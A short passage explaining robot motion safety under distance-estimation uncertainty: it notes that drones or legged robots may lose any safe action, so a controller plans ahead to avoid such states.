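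If the set of possible distances includes zero, the only safe choice is not to move forward. A wheeled robot can stop, but a drone at speed or a legged robot in mid-stride may have no safe action left by then. The controller therefore has to plan ahead to avoid any state from which a plausible estimation error could leave it without a safe action.
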